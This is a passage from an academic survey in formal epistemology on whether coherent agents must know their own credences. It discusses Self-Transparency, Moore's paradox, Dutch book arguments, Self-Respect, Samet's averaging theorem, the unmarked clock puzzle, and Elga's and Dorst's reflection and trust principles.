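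Isaacs and Levinstein concede that the second ranking "may offend austere constructivists", but point out that Joyce had independent reasons for including it. Only this ranking records her doubt. If we delete it, her remaining preferences fit two agents equally well. One gives credence 0.4 to the proposition about herself and follows the new rule, and the other is certain of the proposition and maximises ordinary expected utility. This is Zynda's problem again, with two belief functions and two decision rules behind the same choices. Here, though, both functions obey the probability axioms, and they differ on whether she has any doubt.

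A constructivist who recognises only preferences would therefore have to say that adopting the new rule removes the forecaster's uncertainty, even if she still says she has no idea how confident she is. A constructivist who also recognises comparisons can say that she is as unsure as before, but that her bets no longer reflect it.

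## Whether a coherent agent must know its own credences

Suppose the forecaster buys and sells rain tickets at 60 cents, but she is only 40% confident that her credence in rain is 0.6. She is 30% confident that it is 0.5 and 30% confident that it is 0.7. She violates no axiom for comparisons or preferences, but many philosophers would still call her irrational. Roush lists Savage, Donald Davidson and Sydney Shoemaker among the otherwise very different thinkers who held that a rational person must have more or less accurate beliefs about her own beliefs.

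Self-Transparency is the exact version of this requirement. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, divides it into two conditions, which apply to every proposition q in which the agent has a credence and to every number x:

- *Confidence.* She is either certain that her credence in q is x or certain that it isn't.
- *Accuracy.* If she is certain that her credence in q is x, then it is x. If she is certain that it isn't x, then it isn't.

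The forecaster fails Confidence. She would fail Accuracy if she were certain that her credence in rain was 0.8.

Most of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed that nobody knows her credences to nine decimal places. Barnett points out in *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox* that someone could give up the requirement to know all one's beliefs and still hold that a rational person never believes she lacks a belief she has. Even that weaker requirement would make beliefs unlike the rest of the world, because misleading evidence can lead a rational person to be wrong about the rest of the world.

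### Saying that it is raining and that one doesn't believe it

G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining", though the sentence is consistent and often true. Someone else could say the same thing about the speaker without absurdity. A natural explanation is that rationality requires people to know what they believe. Shoemaker argued that a rational, intelligent person with the concept of belief couldn't be "self-blind", meaning unable to know her own beliefs by introspection.

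Barnett considers several ways of turning Moore's observation into an argument for self-knowledge requirements and concludes that none succeeds. The observation is also weaker evidence for such requirements on credences than on outright beliefs. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) trace the oddity of "It's 40% likely, but I have no idea how likely I think it is" to an assumption that the speaker knows her first clause expresses her credence. She no longer sounds absurd if she says instead that she would guess 40%, but may really think it 30% or 50% likely.

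Roush accepts that a coherent agent can be confident that it is raining and also confident that she lacks that confidence. Coherence generalises logical consistency, and Moore's sentence ("It is raining, but I don't believe it is") is consistent, so anything wrong with asserting it must have another source. An argument that such an agent faces a sure loss would be more powerful, because it would make self-knowledge part of coherence.

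### Uchii's argument from sure loss

In *Higher Order Probabilities and Coherence*, Uchii (1973) argued that credences about credences are coherent only if they obey the probability axioms and one further axiom: P(h) = p if and only if P(P(h) = p) = 1. Here P(P(h) = p) is the agent's credence that her credence in h is p.

The argument for the new axiom needs only one bet. Let B be the proposition that the forecaster's credence in rain is 0.6. Her credence in B is 0.4, so she thinks 40 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if B is true.

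1. A bookie buys the ticket from her for 40 cents.
2. If B is true, she pays out a dollar and loses 60 cents. If B is false, she keeps the 40 cents.
3. B is a statement about her own credence, and it is true. She therefore has no chance of keeping the 40 cents, and is sure to lose 60.

If an agent were certain of a false proposition about her own credence, a bookie could sell her a ticket on it for a dollar, and the ticket would be worthless.

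Roush replies with a parallel case. A coin has landed heads, but a cup hides it. Someone with a credence of 0.4 in heads sells a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. It did, so by the same reasoning the seller is sure to lose 60 cents. But the seller isn't irrational, and a bookie who has looked under the cup can profit only because the seller lacks a piece of information.

In both cases the loss looks sure only because the third step excludes every possible world in which the proposition is false. Excluding those worlds would be legitimate if the proposition were a necessary truth, but the forecaster's credence in rain is contingent, and for all she knows it could be 0.5.

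Uchii's defenders can answer that sure-loss arguments always hold an agent's credences fixed. Roush agrees that they should, because an agent's credences set the prices at which she will bet. But nobody has offered the agent a ticket on rain, so her credence in rain does not set a price here. Her credence in B, which is 0.4, sets the price of a ticket on B.

Pust, in *Dutch Books and Logical Form*, defends the argument that a coherent agent must know its own credences. In his example, Charlotte's credence that London is a capital city is 0.75, but she has a credence of 0.2 that her credence about London isn't 0.75. She will therefore stake 20 cents to win a dollar if it isn't. Pust cites a version by Milne in which the bookie also has her buy and sell a London ticket at 75 cents, so that the two trades cancel out. She finds both trades fair only if her credence is exactly 0.75, so she loses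 20 cents in every possible case in which she finds the whole package fair.

This is a stronger result than Uchii's, but "sure loss" could mean two things here. Charlotte loses in every case in which she would accept the package, but the package doesn't lose in every case, because it would pay 80 cents if her credence in London were 0.5. An ordinary Dutch book is a sure loss in both senses, and it shows that the agent puts two values on the same thing. Charlotte's London bets cancel, leaving one bet on a false proposition, and having some credence in a contingent falsehood isn't incoherent.

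Mahtani (2015) blocks the argument differently in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, by counting an agent as incoherent only if her bets would lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. Someone with credences of 0.6 in "all whales are mammals" and 0.5 in its negation loses whatever "whales" and "mammals" mean. But if "credence" meant half of a person's credence, Charlotte would win her bet, since half of 0.75 isn't 0.75.

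Pust objects that this test is too lenient. It would also excuse someone who doubts that nothing is both red and green all over, because that isn't a truth of standard logic. Pust adds that "my", "now" and "credence" may be logical terms, whose meanings the test must hold fixed. Both points are reasonable, but they count only against Mahtani's way of stopping the argument. Even with the meaning of "credence" fixed, Charlotte could have had a different credence.

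Pust also objects to Mahtani's analogy between ignorance of one's credences and ignorance of one's blood group, because nobody evaluates a blood group as rational or irrational, or expects to discover it by introspection. This difference explains why self-knowledge seems natural to ask of a rational agent, but it doesn't mean that an agent who lacks it faces a sure loss.

### Self-Respect

An indirect argument for Accuracy goes through a principle that Christensen calls Self-Respect:

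P(q | P(q) = x) = x

The forecaster's credence in rain, conditional on her credence in rain being 0.7, should be 0.7. This requirement concerns how she treats her own credence as evidence about the weather, not the trivial fact that if her credence is 0.7 then it is 0.7. The probability axioms alone don't imply it.

Coherence and Self-Transparency together imply that P(q | P(q) = x) = x whenever this conditional credence has a value. If it has a value, the agent's credence that P(q) = x can't be 0, because a conditional credence is usually defined only when its condition has nonzero probability. By Confidence, her credence that P(q) = x is either 1 or 0, so she is certain that P(q) = x. Supposing something she is already certain of doesn't change her credences, so P(q | P(q) = x) equals P(q). Since she is certain that P(q) = x, Accuracy implies that P(q) is x.

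In the other direction, Self-Respect implies that if an agent is certain that her credence is x, then it is x. It doesn't imply Confidence, as the forecaster shows. If she follows Self-Respect, her credence in rain is the average of the three credences she thinks she might have, weighted by how likely she thinks each one:

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.6

That is the credence she has, so she is coherent and obeys Self-Respect about rain while being unsure of her credence in it. (Roush makes the same point with only two possible values, but that can't work. If the values were 0.6 and 0.7, the average would be above 0.6 unless she was certain of 0.6.)

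Zollman and Dorst note that an agent who obeys Self-Respect for every proposition, including propositions about her own credences, must be certain what her credences are, provided she gives some credence to having the credences she actually has. Without that assumption, she could be 50% confident of rain yet sure that she was either certain of rain or certain of no rain, with even odds on which. She would satisfy Self-Respect by trusting whichever certainty she supposed she had, but she would be wrong about her own credences.

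Christensen's counterexample to Self-Respect uses a credence that you probably don't have. In it, reputable psychologists tell you that people in your culture, even those who sincerely deny it, quite probably have a credence of about 0.0001 that they are the Messiah. You ought to give some credence to having this credence yourself. But on the supposition that you do have it, the probability that you are the Messiah must still be below one in a million, because millions of others have the same credence. Self-Respect would make that probability one in ten thousand.

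*Self-Respect Regained* (2011) defends the principle, or a mild weakening of it, by appealing to Moore's paradox. Christensen had already argued that the Messiah case isn't much like Moore's, because you make a conditional judgement about a credence you think you almost certainly lack, rather than asserting that you have the credence and that it is too high.

Self-Respect is harder to violate coherently when an agent is confident and right about her credence. Suppose the forecaster's credence in sunshine tomorrow is 0.8, and she is 90% confident that her credence is 0.8. She also thinks she is an optimist, so conditional on her credence being 0.8, she gives sunshine only 0.6. This contributes 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 to her credence in sunshine, and the remaining possibilities can add at most 0.1. To be coherent, she would need a credence between 0.54 and 0.64, but hers is 0.8. Christensen concludes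 that the closer a coherent agent comes to knowing her credence, the closer she must come to satisfying Self-Respect about it.

The same arithmetic applies to other people's credences. If Christensen's credence in sunshine is close to his wife's, and he is confident and right about what hers is, he can't coherently think hers is much too high. In both cases, the constraint comes from the ordinary requirement to treat as evidence whatever he takes to be evidence.

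Christensen also objects directly to Confidence. Even an agent with flawless introspection would need some reason to think it flawless, and no evidence could justify complete certainty about that. If so, an ideally rational agent would have to violate Confidence.

### Three bets against a self-doubter

Roush takes the sure-loss argument for Self-Respect from Teddy Seidenfeld, who endorses it and thinks Savage regarded it as obvious. Suppose the forecaster's credence in rain is 0.7 on the supposition that her credence in rain is 0.5, and that she gives that supposition a credence of 0.5. A bookie offers three bets:

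- *The conditional bet.* She buys a $1 rain ticket for 70 cents. If her credence in rain isn't 0.5, the sale is off and she gets her money back.
- *The bet on herself.* She pays 5 cents for a ticket that pays 10 cents if her credence in rain is 0.5.
- *The plain bet.* She sells a $1 rain ticket for 50 cents. The bookie offers this bet only if her credence in rain is 0.5, in which case she will think it fair.

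Her gains and losses in cents are as follows.

| | Credence 0.5, rain | Credence 0.5, dry | Credence not 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet | +30 | −70 | 0 |
| Bet on herself | +5 | +5 | −5 |
| Plain bet | −50 | +50 | not offered |
| Total | −15 | −15 | −5 |

She loses in every column. If her credence is 0.5, she loses 20 cents on the conditional bet and the plain bet together, since she buys at 70 and sells at 50. She wins back 5 cents on the bet on her own credence, so her net loss is 15 cents. If the other two bets don't go ahead, she loses 5 cents on the bet on her own credence.

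Roush objects that the table treats the plain bet like the other two, although the forecaster may not be willing to make it. The two assumptions about her don't settle her credence in rain, which also depends on how likely she thinks rain is if her credence isn't 0.5. If she gives rain a probability of 0.5 in that case, her credence in rain is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6, and she would not sell a rain ticket for 50 cents, as she would if her credence were 0.5.

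Christensen's objection to a similar set of bets seems to me more decisive, because it shows that the bookie has to know the agent's credence, which she is unsure of herself. If her credence isn't 0.5, she makes only the first two bets, which would have gained her 35 cents if her credence had been 0.5 and it had rained. If her credence is 0.5, she makes all three, which would have gained her 45 cents if her credence had been something else and it had stayed dry. Neither set loses in every possible case, so the bookie needs to know her credence to choose the set that makes him a profit.

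Dutch book arguments normally allow the bookie to know the agent's credences, so this bookie breaks no rule. But the rule is harmless only when the bets are about something other than those credences. Briggs (2009) likewise distinguished Dutch books that reveal incoherence from those that reveal less serious defects.

### No Gratuitous Interference

Roush proposes that agents who may be wrong about their own credences should follow another principle, called No Gratuitous Interference:

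P(H | P(H) = x) = P(H)

A forecaster's credence in rain should not change when she supposes that she has a certain credence in rain. The thought is that merely having a credence is not a reason to have it.

The principle applies only if the agent has no credence in any other statement of probability that bears on H, whether alone or in combination with P(H) = x. If the forecaster has a view about how often it rains when she is 80% confident, for instance, this condition isn't met, and Roush has a separate calibration rule for such cases. Most experienced forecasters have such a view, so the principle will seldom apply to them.

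Where No Gratuitous Interference applies, it permits a mistake that Self-Respect rules out. Suppose the forecaster's credence in rain is 0.6, but she is certain that it is 0.8. If she is coherent, her credence in rain given something she is certain of must still be 0.6. No Gratuitous Interference also requires 0.6, whereas Self-Respect requires 0.8. She can therefore be coherent and follow No Gratuitous Interference while being wrong about her own credence. This example is enough to establish Roush's conclusion that coherence doesn't require Accuracy.

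Roush also claims that the principle protects any agent from sure loss, however inaccurate her beliefs about her credences, and offers a table of bets as proof. The table doesn't establish this, because it prices the conditional bet according to the agent's credence in rain in each possible world. The price is 50 cents in worlds where that credence is 0.5 and a different amount in the others. Her totals then match those of an agent who follows Self-Respect, but she has to accept or refuse the conditional bet at the price she actually thinks fair.

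Suppose the agent's credence in rain is 0.7, but she gives a credence of 0.5 to the claim that her credence in rain is 0.5. Under No Gratuitous Interference, her fair price for the conditional bet is 70 cents. She accepts that bet and the bet about her own credence, and she would accept the plain bet if her credence in rain were 0.5. These are Seidenfeld's three bets again, with the same total in every column.

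She too can give Christensen's reply to those bets. Her credences are coherent, since 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.7, and this protects her from an ordinary Dutch book. Coherence also protected the forecaster who violated Self-Respect and arrived at 0.6. That forecaster didn't follow No Gratuitous Interference either, because her credence on the supposition was 0.7. Whether bets can exploit a coherent agent's ignorance of herself in some other way is a question for the theory of choice.

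### Whether credences about credences collapse

Savage had a different worry, which he connected with Max Woodbury, that credences about credences reduce to a single number as precise as the one they were supposed to replace. Someone who finds 0.6 too precise might instead describe the forecaster's confidence as spread over several values, with 0.3 on 0.5, 0.4 on 0.6 and 0.3 on 0.7. The probability axioms require her credence in rain to be the weighted average of her credences in rain given each of those values. If she follows Self-Respect, that average is exactly 0.6.

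The argument succeeds against that use of higher-order credences. A theorist who wants to represent imprecise confidence needs something else, such as a set of probability functions. Roush points out that the argument relies only on the averaging rule. It neither assumes nor implies that the agent knows her own credences, and it doesn't even depend on Self-Respect, since the average is a single number whatever the conditional credences are.

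To say that higher-order credences are idle is a further claim. *Higher Order Probabilities*, a 1987 paper, shows that the marginals of a joint probability distribution can always replace them. In the forecaster's case, the joint distribution would assign a probability to each combination of weather and credence, and the rain entries would add up to 0.6. This removes the need for a second kind of probability, but the joint distribution still contains her opinions about her own credence, which the single figure of 0.6 leaves out.

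Those opinions can affect her bets and her other credences. Suppose a colleague also has a credence of 0.6 in rain but is certain that her credence is 0.6. Each is offered a ticket that pays $1 if her own credence in rain is 0.6. The colleague would pay up to $1 for her ticket, and the forecaster only up to 40 cents. If someone who has studied the forecaster's past bets convinces her that her credence is 0.7, and she follows Self-Respect, she will raise her credence in rain to 0.7. The colleague has ruled out learning that her credence is anything other than 0.6. If everyone satisfied Self-Transparency, higher-order credences would all be 0 or 1 and could have no bearing on anything else.

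### Whether doubt about a credence erodes it

The averaging rule also answers the worry that Parent takes from Hume. Suppose your credence in a proposition is 0.95, and you are 90% confident that your credence is 0.95. Multiplying the two gives 0.855. If you are only 90% confident that the 90% figure is right, multiplying again gives about 0.77, and enough repetitions bring the result close to zero. Some philosophers have rejected higher-order credences for this reason, though Parent argues that Lewis's Principal Principle rules out rejecting them.

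The multiplication leaves out part of the calculation. It counts the 90% of cases in which your credence is 0.95 and ignores the other 10%, as if the proposition had to be false whenever you were wrong about yourself. Suppose you follow Self-Respect and think your credence might instead be 0.9 or 1, with 5% confidence in each. The full sum is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.95

and nothing has eroded. An agent who follows No Gratuitous Interference also stays at 0.95, because every term in the sum uses the same credence.

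Doubts that all point the same way create pressure to change. If the only alternative you take seriously is 0.85, the sum is 0.94, and a credence of 0.95 doesn't fit your opinions about yourself. You then have to revise something, but it could be those opinions rather than the credence. Doubts that all pointed upwards would create the same pressure in the other direction, so credences don't generally erode towards zero. Stopping the erosion doesn't require the certainty that Parent looked for.

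### Learning a credence by acting on it

Zollman and Dorst offer what I think is the best remaining case for self-knowledge, and it doesn't depend on treating a contingent fact as necessary. Suppose the forecaster knows that she reliably acts on her credences. When she is about to post a price of 60 cents for rain tickets, she can infer from that number that her credence is 0.6. Even if she only accepts or refuses other people's offers, she can learn something about her credence from each answer. She could also commit to a scoring rule, a payment scheme under which she does best by announcing her real credence, and then see what she announces.

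So she may learn her own credences the first time she acts in a way that reveals them. If she doesn't, she has ignored available evidence. Zollman and Dorst leave open how serious a failing this is. Not using the test might be like not using a brain scanner, which isn't irrational, or like missing a simple step of reasoning, which is.

The argument depends on her knowing that her actions match her credences. In some cognitive science models, the match is imperfect. In one, a person's credence is a precise number, but random error shifts it each time she uses it. In another, she imagines a sample of possibilities and acts on the proportion in which the proposition is true. If the forecaster's credence is 0.6 and she draws ten samples, she will act on exactly 0.6 only about a quarter of the time. About one time in six, she will act as if she were at least 80% confident. One posted price is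 then evidence about her credence, but a coherent agent who knew about the noise would still be unsure what her credence was.

Roush argues that such uncertainty can even be useful. An employer may or may not have a biased credence about women's competence. If she is certain that she is unbiased, she takes no precautions. If she is unsure, she hides the applicants' names, which costs a little but, in Roush's example, removes any effect of bias. Roush assigns illustrative payoffs for the quality of the hiring and for being right or wrong about oneself. Added together, they are:

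| | Certain she is unbiased | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 4 | 1 |
| Biased | −3 | 3 |

With these figures, certainty does better on average only if the chance that she is unbiased is more than two in three. But the benefit of uncertainty comes from hiding the names, and an employer who *knew* that she was biased would hide them too. The example shows that false certainty about oneself can lead to worse decisions. It gives the employer no reason to prefer remaining uncertain to finding out whether she is biased.

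## Models of credences about one's own credences

The forecaster whose credence in rain was 0.6 thought her credence might be 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, and those values averaged to 0.6. This seemed a coherent way to be unsure of herself, but that checked only one proposition. She also has credences about how confident she is that her credence is 0.6, and checking her opinions one at a time won't show whether they can all obey the same principle. We also need to know what she would believe if her credence in rain were 0.5 or 0.7, which a list of her actual credences doesn't include.

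### A credence function for every world

The standard model, which Gärdenfors's logic of comparisons also used, gives the agent a probability function Pᵥ at each world v. The proposition "My credence in q is x" is then the set of worlds v where Pᵥ(q) = x.

Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, gives an example with two worlds in which you hear an argument that a universal basic income is affordable. Good arguments usually seem good, but so do most of the bad arguments that people repeat in public, which makes a bad argument harder to recognise than a good one.

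| | Credence that the argument is good | Credence that it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| If it is good | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| If it is bad | 0.4 | 0.6 |

These numbers determine all your higher-order credences. You have credence 0.8 that the argument is good only if it is good. So your credence that you have this credence is 0.8 if the argument is good and 0.4 if it is bad. If the argument is good, you are therefore 20% confident that you are 40% confident that you are 80% confident that it is good. Dorst intends the table to give the credences you ought to have, but the arithmetic is the same for the credences you actually have.

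The model also makes you certain of the table, because each row gives all its weight to the table's two worlds. A theorist can represent doubts about the table by adding worlds with other credence functions, but you will then be certain of the larger table.

### When a credence is the average of one's possible credences

Brian Skyrms discussed higher-order credences in *Causal Necessity* (1980) and showed that Self-Respect implies the kind of averaging condition that the forecaster's credence in rain satisfied.

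In *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities*, Gaifman (2016, first published in 1986) separates the agent's present credences from the probability functions at the worlds, which may belong to an expert or to the agent herself. Some of Gaifman's axioms make the functions at the worlds obey the laws of probability. The most important axiom connects these functions with the agent's credences. Her credence in q, given that the probability of q at the actual world lies in a certain interval, must lie in that interval too, whatever else she learns about the probabilities at that world. Gaifman uses intervals because every exact value of a continuously varying quantity may have probability zero.

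Skyrms and Jeffrey saw principles like these as a significant departure from the assumption that agents know their own credences. Samet (2000), in *Quantified Beliefs and Believed Quantities*, proved that the departure is small. In Samet's model, an agent estimates a quantity by averaging its possible values, weighted by her credences. A credence in q is then her estimate of a quantity that is 1 if q is true and 0 if it is false. Samet considers three axioms:

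- *Consistent estimation.* The agent's estimate of her own estimate of a quantity equals her estimate of the quantity. If John estimates his neighbour's age at 75, he also estimates his estimate at 75, though he may be unsure what it is.
- *Averaging.* Her credence in q is the average of the credences in q that she thinks she might have.
- *Conditioning.* Her credence in q, given that her credence in q lies in a certain interval, lies in that interval. This is Self-Respect restated for intervals.

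If any one of these axioms holds at every world, so do the other two, and at every world the agent is certain that she is introspective. An agent is introspective if, whenever her credence in a proposition is at least p, she is certain that it is at least p.

Samet's proof uses the theory of Markov chains, but a shorter argument works for finitely many worlds. Let f be the agent's credence in rain, which varies from world to world. At any world, averaging makes her estimate of f equal to the value of f there. Her estimate of f² is therefore at least the square of that value, because an average of squares is never less than the square of the average. The two are equal only if she is certain what f is. So her estimate of her estimate of f² is at least as high as her estimate of f², and it is strictly higher if she gives any weight to a world at which she is unsure of f. Consistent estimation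 requires the two estimates to be equal, so she gives no weight to such worlds.

The forecaster can therefore follow these axioms at every world only if she is mistakenly certain that she knows her credence in rain, when in fact she can't tell whether it is 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. Zollman and Dorst's agent, who was 50% confident of rain but sure that she was certain one way or the other, made the same mistake. If the forecaster gives any weight to having exactly the credences she has, including her doubts about them, averaging must fail for some proposition at some world.

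The converse of the theorem is false. In Samet's counterexample there are three worlds. At worlds 1 and 2, the agent divides her credence equally between those two, and at world 3 she is certain that she is at world 1. At every world she is certain that she is introspective, but at world 3 she isn't, because her credence in being at world 1 is 1 and she is certain that it is 1/2.

### The unmarked clock

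Averaging also fails in an ordinary-looking case. Timothy Williamson imagined glancing at a clock with one hand and no markings. In Dorst's version, the hand can point to any of twelve positions. A glance tells the viewer roughly where the hand is, and if it is at n, she divides her credence equally among n − 1, n and n + 1.

Suppose the hand is at 2, and let F be the proposition that it is at 1 or 3.

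| Hand at | Positions she leaves open | Her credence in F | F is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11, 12, 1 | 1/3 | false |
| 1 | 12, 1, 2 | 1/3 | true |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2/3 | false |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 1/3 | true |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 1/3 | false |
| 5 to 11 | none of 1 and 3 | 0 | false |

Her credence in F is 2/3, but only position 2 gives her that credence, and F is false there. So her credence in F is 0 given that her credence in F is 2/3. Her credence in F is 1 given that her credence in F is 1/3, because the only positions she leaves open with that credence are 1 and 3, where F is true. Her estimate of her own credence in F is 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9, well below her actual credence of 2/3.

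In *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, Elga (2013) describes a clock whose minute hand jumps from one minute to the next. If the clock reads 12:17, the viewer should be 99% confident that the time is within a minute of 12:17. If it reads 12:16 or 12:18, she should be less confident of that. She can't tell these times apart, so she has to regard her 99% confidence as definitely not too low and probably too high.

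That sounds like the attitude of Elga's character Pangloss, who is 99% confident that the next peace talks will succeed. Pangloss also thinks he is often too confident of good outcomes and never too doubtful of them. Together, these attitudes seem irrational, while the viewer seems to be making sensible use of imperfect eyesight.

The puzzle doesn't depend much on the equal thirds. Suppose the viewer instead gives the true position credence 1/2 and each neighbour 1/4. When the hand is at 2, her credence in F is 1/2. It stays 1/2 conditional on her having that credence, since she would have it at positions 1, 2 and 3. F is then no longer a problem, but she is certain that the hand is at 1, 2 or 3 while being only 50% confident that she is certain of it.

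It does depend on her credences following the hand exactly. McCutcheon (2018), *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, objects that ideal agents are subject to random but not systematic error, which the puzzle doesn't account for. We can model random error by supposing that the viewer's eyes give her a reading that is equally likely to be right, one too low or one too high. If she knows that her reading is 2, she divides her credence equally between 1, 2 and 3, wherever the hand is. Her credence in F is then 2/3, and it stays 2/3 when she conditions on its being 2/3, because she learns only what her reading was.

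This removes the puzzle only if she can identify the reading exactly. If readings of 2 and 3 feel much alike, her credences may depend on a reading she can't quite identify, and the same problem arises for the reading as for the hand.

### Elga's revised reflection principle

Elga traces the puzzle to a principle called Rational Reflection. Let P be the credence function of a rational person, and let P′ be a function she thinks might be ideal, meaning perfectly rational for her to have in her situation. For any proposition H, the principle requires

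P(H | P′ is ideal) = P′(H)

The principle that P(H | P′ is ideal) = P′(H), where P is a rational agent's credence function, seems to follow from a claim that is harder to deny, that a rational agent who is certain what credences she ought to have will have them. But if H is "P′ is ideal", the left side is 1, so P′ must assign credence 1 to the claim that P′ is ideal. The same holds for every function the agent thinks might be ideal, so she must be certain that rationality requires certainty about what is rational.

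That requirement is too strong. Carr's Jane, who had been warned about her tea, had rational credences but could not reasonably be certain that they were rational. Elga makes the same point with a pilot who gets a warning from ground control that he will probably soon be short of oxygen.

The revised principle gives P′ the same information that the agent is supposing:

P(H | P′ is ideal) = P′(H | P′ is ideal)

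Elga explains the change by treating the functions that might be ideal as a panel of purported experts. If you suppose that Sherlock is the true expert, you know something he may not, so you should adopt the credences he would have on learning that he is the expert. Similarly, if you suppose that many people will carry umbrellas tomorrow, you should ask how likely Sherlock thinks rain is given the umbrellas.

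On the clock, the function that is ideal at 2 gives F a credence of 2/3. But if that function is ideal, the hand must be at 2, so conditional on its being ideal, both the viewer and the function give F a credence of 0. The viewer therefore obeys the revised principle. Pangloss's confidence can't be defended this way. If he thinks the ideal credence in success is either 99% or 66%, each about equally likely, he can be 99% confident overall only if he is about 99% confident even on the supposition that 66% is ideal. But the fact that 66% is ideal would be no evidence that the talks will succeed. For the viewer, by contrast, a lower ideal credence that the time is within a minute of 12:17 can be conclusive evidence that it is, because among the times she takes seriously, only 12:16 and 12:18 would make that credence ideal.

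### Trust

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) argue that the revised principle is too weak. Suppose there are two possibilities, a and b, and you are 50% confident of each. An expert has credence 0.8 in b if a is actual, and credence 0.8 in a if b is actual. If you suppose that the expert has the credences that go with a, you become certain of a, and so would the expert on learning that those are their credences. The same holds for b. You therefore obey the revised principle, even though you know that the expert favours the wrong possibility.

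Their alternative begins with a condition they call Simple Trust. If P is the expert's credence function, whatever it is, and π is yours, then for every proposition q and number t,

π(q | P(q) ≥ t) ≥ t

If you learn that the expert is at least 80% confident of q, you should be at least 80% confident of it. You can be more confident than that, since the expert may not know how confident she is. The argument about basic income meets this condition. Given that the credence that it is good is at least 80%, you can be certain that it is good. The original reflection principle would have required a credence of exactly 80%.

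The clock model fails because, at position 2, F is certainly false given that the credence in F is at least 2/3. Dorst describes a more striking failure. If the hand is at an odd position, the viewer's credence that it is at an odd position is 1/3, because both neighbouring positions are even. If it is at an even position, her credence that it is at an odd position is 2/3. Wherever the hand is, she is more confident in the wrong answer about whether its position is odd or even, and she can work this out before she looks.

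Simple Trust is too weak, even when it also covers conditional credences. Dorst and colleagues used a computer to find a counterexample with three worlds and a quantity that takes the values 29, −3 and −13.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Estimate of the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's credences at world 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| Expert's credences at world 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
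| Expert's credences at world 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Your credences | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |

You trust this expert about every proposition, yet your estimate of the quantity is negative even though you know the expert's is positive in every world. Their final principle, Total Trust, rules this out by applying the condition to estimates as well as credences. Given that the expert's estimate of any quantity is at least t, yours must be at least t. They prove that this is equivalent to preferring, for every decision, that it be made using the expert's credences. Total Trust is weaker than the original reflection principle but stronger than Elga's revision.

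Some philosophers think that trust demands too much. Dorst reports an objection from Williamson and Nilanjan Das, which we can illustrate with two instruments. If an instrument works, you can tell, but if it is broken, you can't tell whether it works. When both are broken, you might reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four combinations. When exactly one works, you should be 50% confident that both do, and when both work, you should be certain of it. Suppose both are broken, and you learn that you should be at least 50% confident that both work. This leaves three equally likely combinations, so you become only 1/3 confident that both work, and Simple Trust fails. It would hold if you had started with 2/5 for both working and 1/5 for each of the others, but it isn't obvious why rationality should require those weights.

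### Credences one ought to have and credences one has

P means different things in these works. Samet's functions represent beliefs the agent actually holds. Elga relates an agent's actual credences to the ones that would be ideal for her. In *Higher-Order Evidence*, P is always the rational credence function. In *Deference Done Better*, P can belong to any expert, including another person or one's evidence.

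The difference affects what the viewer of the clock is unsure about. Elga acknowledges that the puzzle may seem to assume that the viewer has perfect access to her exact credences. Suppose she does, and finds that they are centred on 2. If she also knew that they were ideal, she could infer that the hand was at 2. But the hand may be at 3, in which case she ought to have centred her credences there, so she has to doubt that they are ideal. Carr uses the term "transparent modesty" for this combination of doubt about one's rationality and no doubt about one's attitudes. On the other reading, the viewer's actual credences follow the hand, and she can't tell by introspection which credences she has, though she may have no doubt that they are rational.

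Samet's theorem and the proof that Rational Reflection excludes self-doubt hold whether the functions represent the beliefs an agent has or the beliefs she ought to have. Elga's diagnosis of the clock also applies in both cases. If the viewer knows how her credences vary with the hand, she can work out where the hand is by learning what they are, just as she could by learning what they ought to be. It is then reasonable for her to violate Self-Respect about F.

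The reasons for deferring to the credences one ought to have don't carry over to the credences one actually has. Elga starts from the principle that a rational agent who is certain what her credences ought to be has those credences. The corresponding principle for actual credences, that an agent who is certain what her credences are has those credences, is Accuracy, which coherence doesn't require. An agent also has less reason to defer to credences she merely happens to have. Christensen's Messiah case, in which you should regard an unnoticed credence of 0.0001 as far too high, is a counterexample to Simple Trust with t = 0.0001. It can also be a counterexample to Elga's revised principle, if learning whose credence it is would leave the deluded credence unchanged.

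Applied to actual credences, trust is best understood as describing when it makes sense to rely on one's own confidence. Dorst and colleagues allow deference to be restricted to a topic. For example, you might defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. Similarly, an agent unsure of her own credences might trust them about rain but distrust them about her own importance.

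### A credence that makes itself wrong

In all of these cases, the agent could at least imagine knowing her own credences exactly. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, discusses a sentence that casts doubt on this. The sentence, s, is true exactly when a woman named Annie has a credence below 0.5 in s. Suppose that Annie is coherent and certain of this equivalence. Suppose also that she satisfies Self-Transparency, so she is certain what her credence in s is, and she is right.

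1. If her credence in s is 0.5 or more, she is certain that it is. She is therefore certain that s is false, and by coherence her credence in s is 0.
2. If her credence in s is below 0.5, she is certain that it is. She is therefore certain that s is true, and her credence in s is 1.

Each case contradicts itself. A coherent agent who is certain of how s works can't also know her own credence in it.

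The unmarked clock already contains a proposition of this kind. The hand is at an odd position exactly when the viewer's credence that it is at an odd position is below 0.5, and she is certain of this. She is coherent, and she avoids the contradiction because she doesn't know what her credence is.

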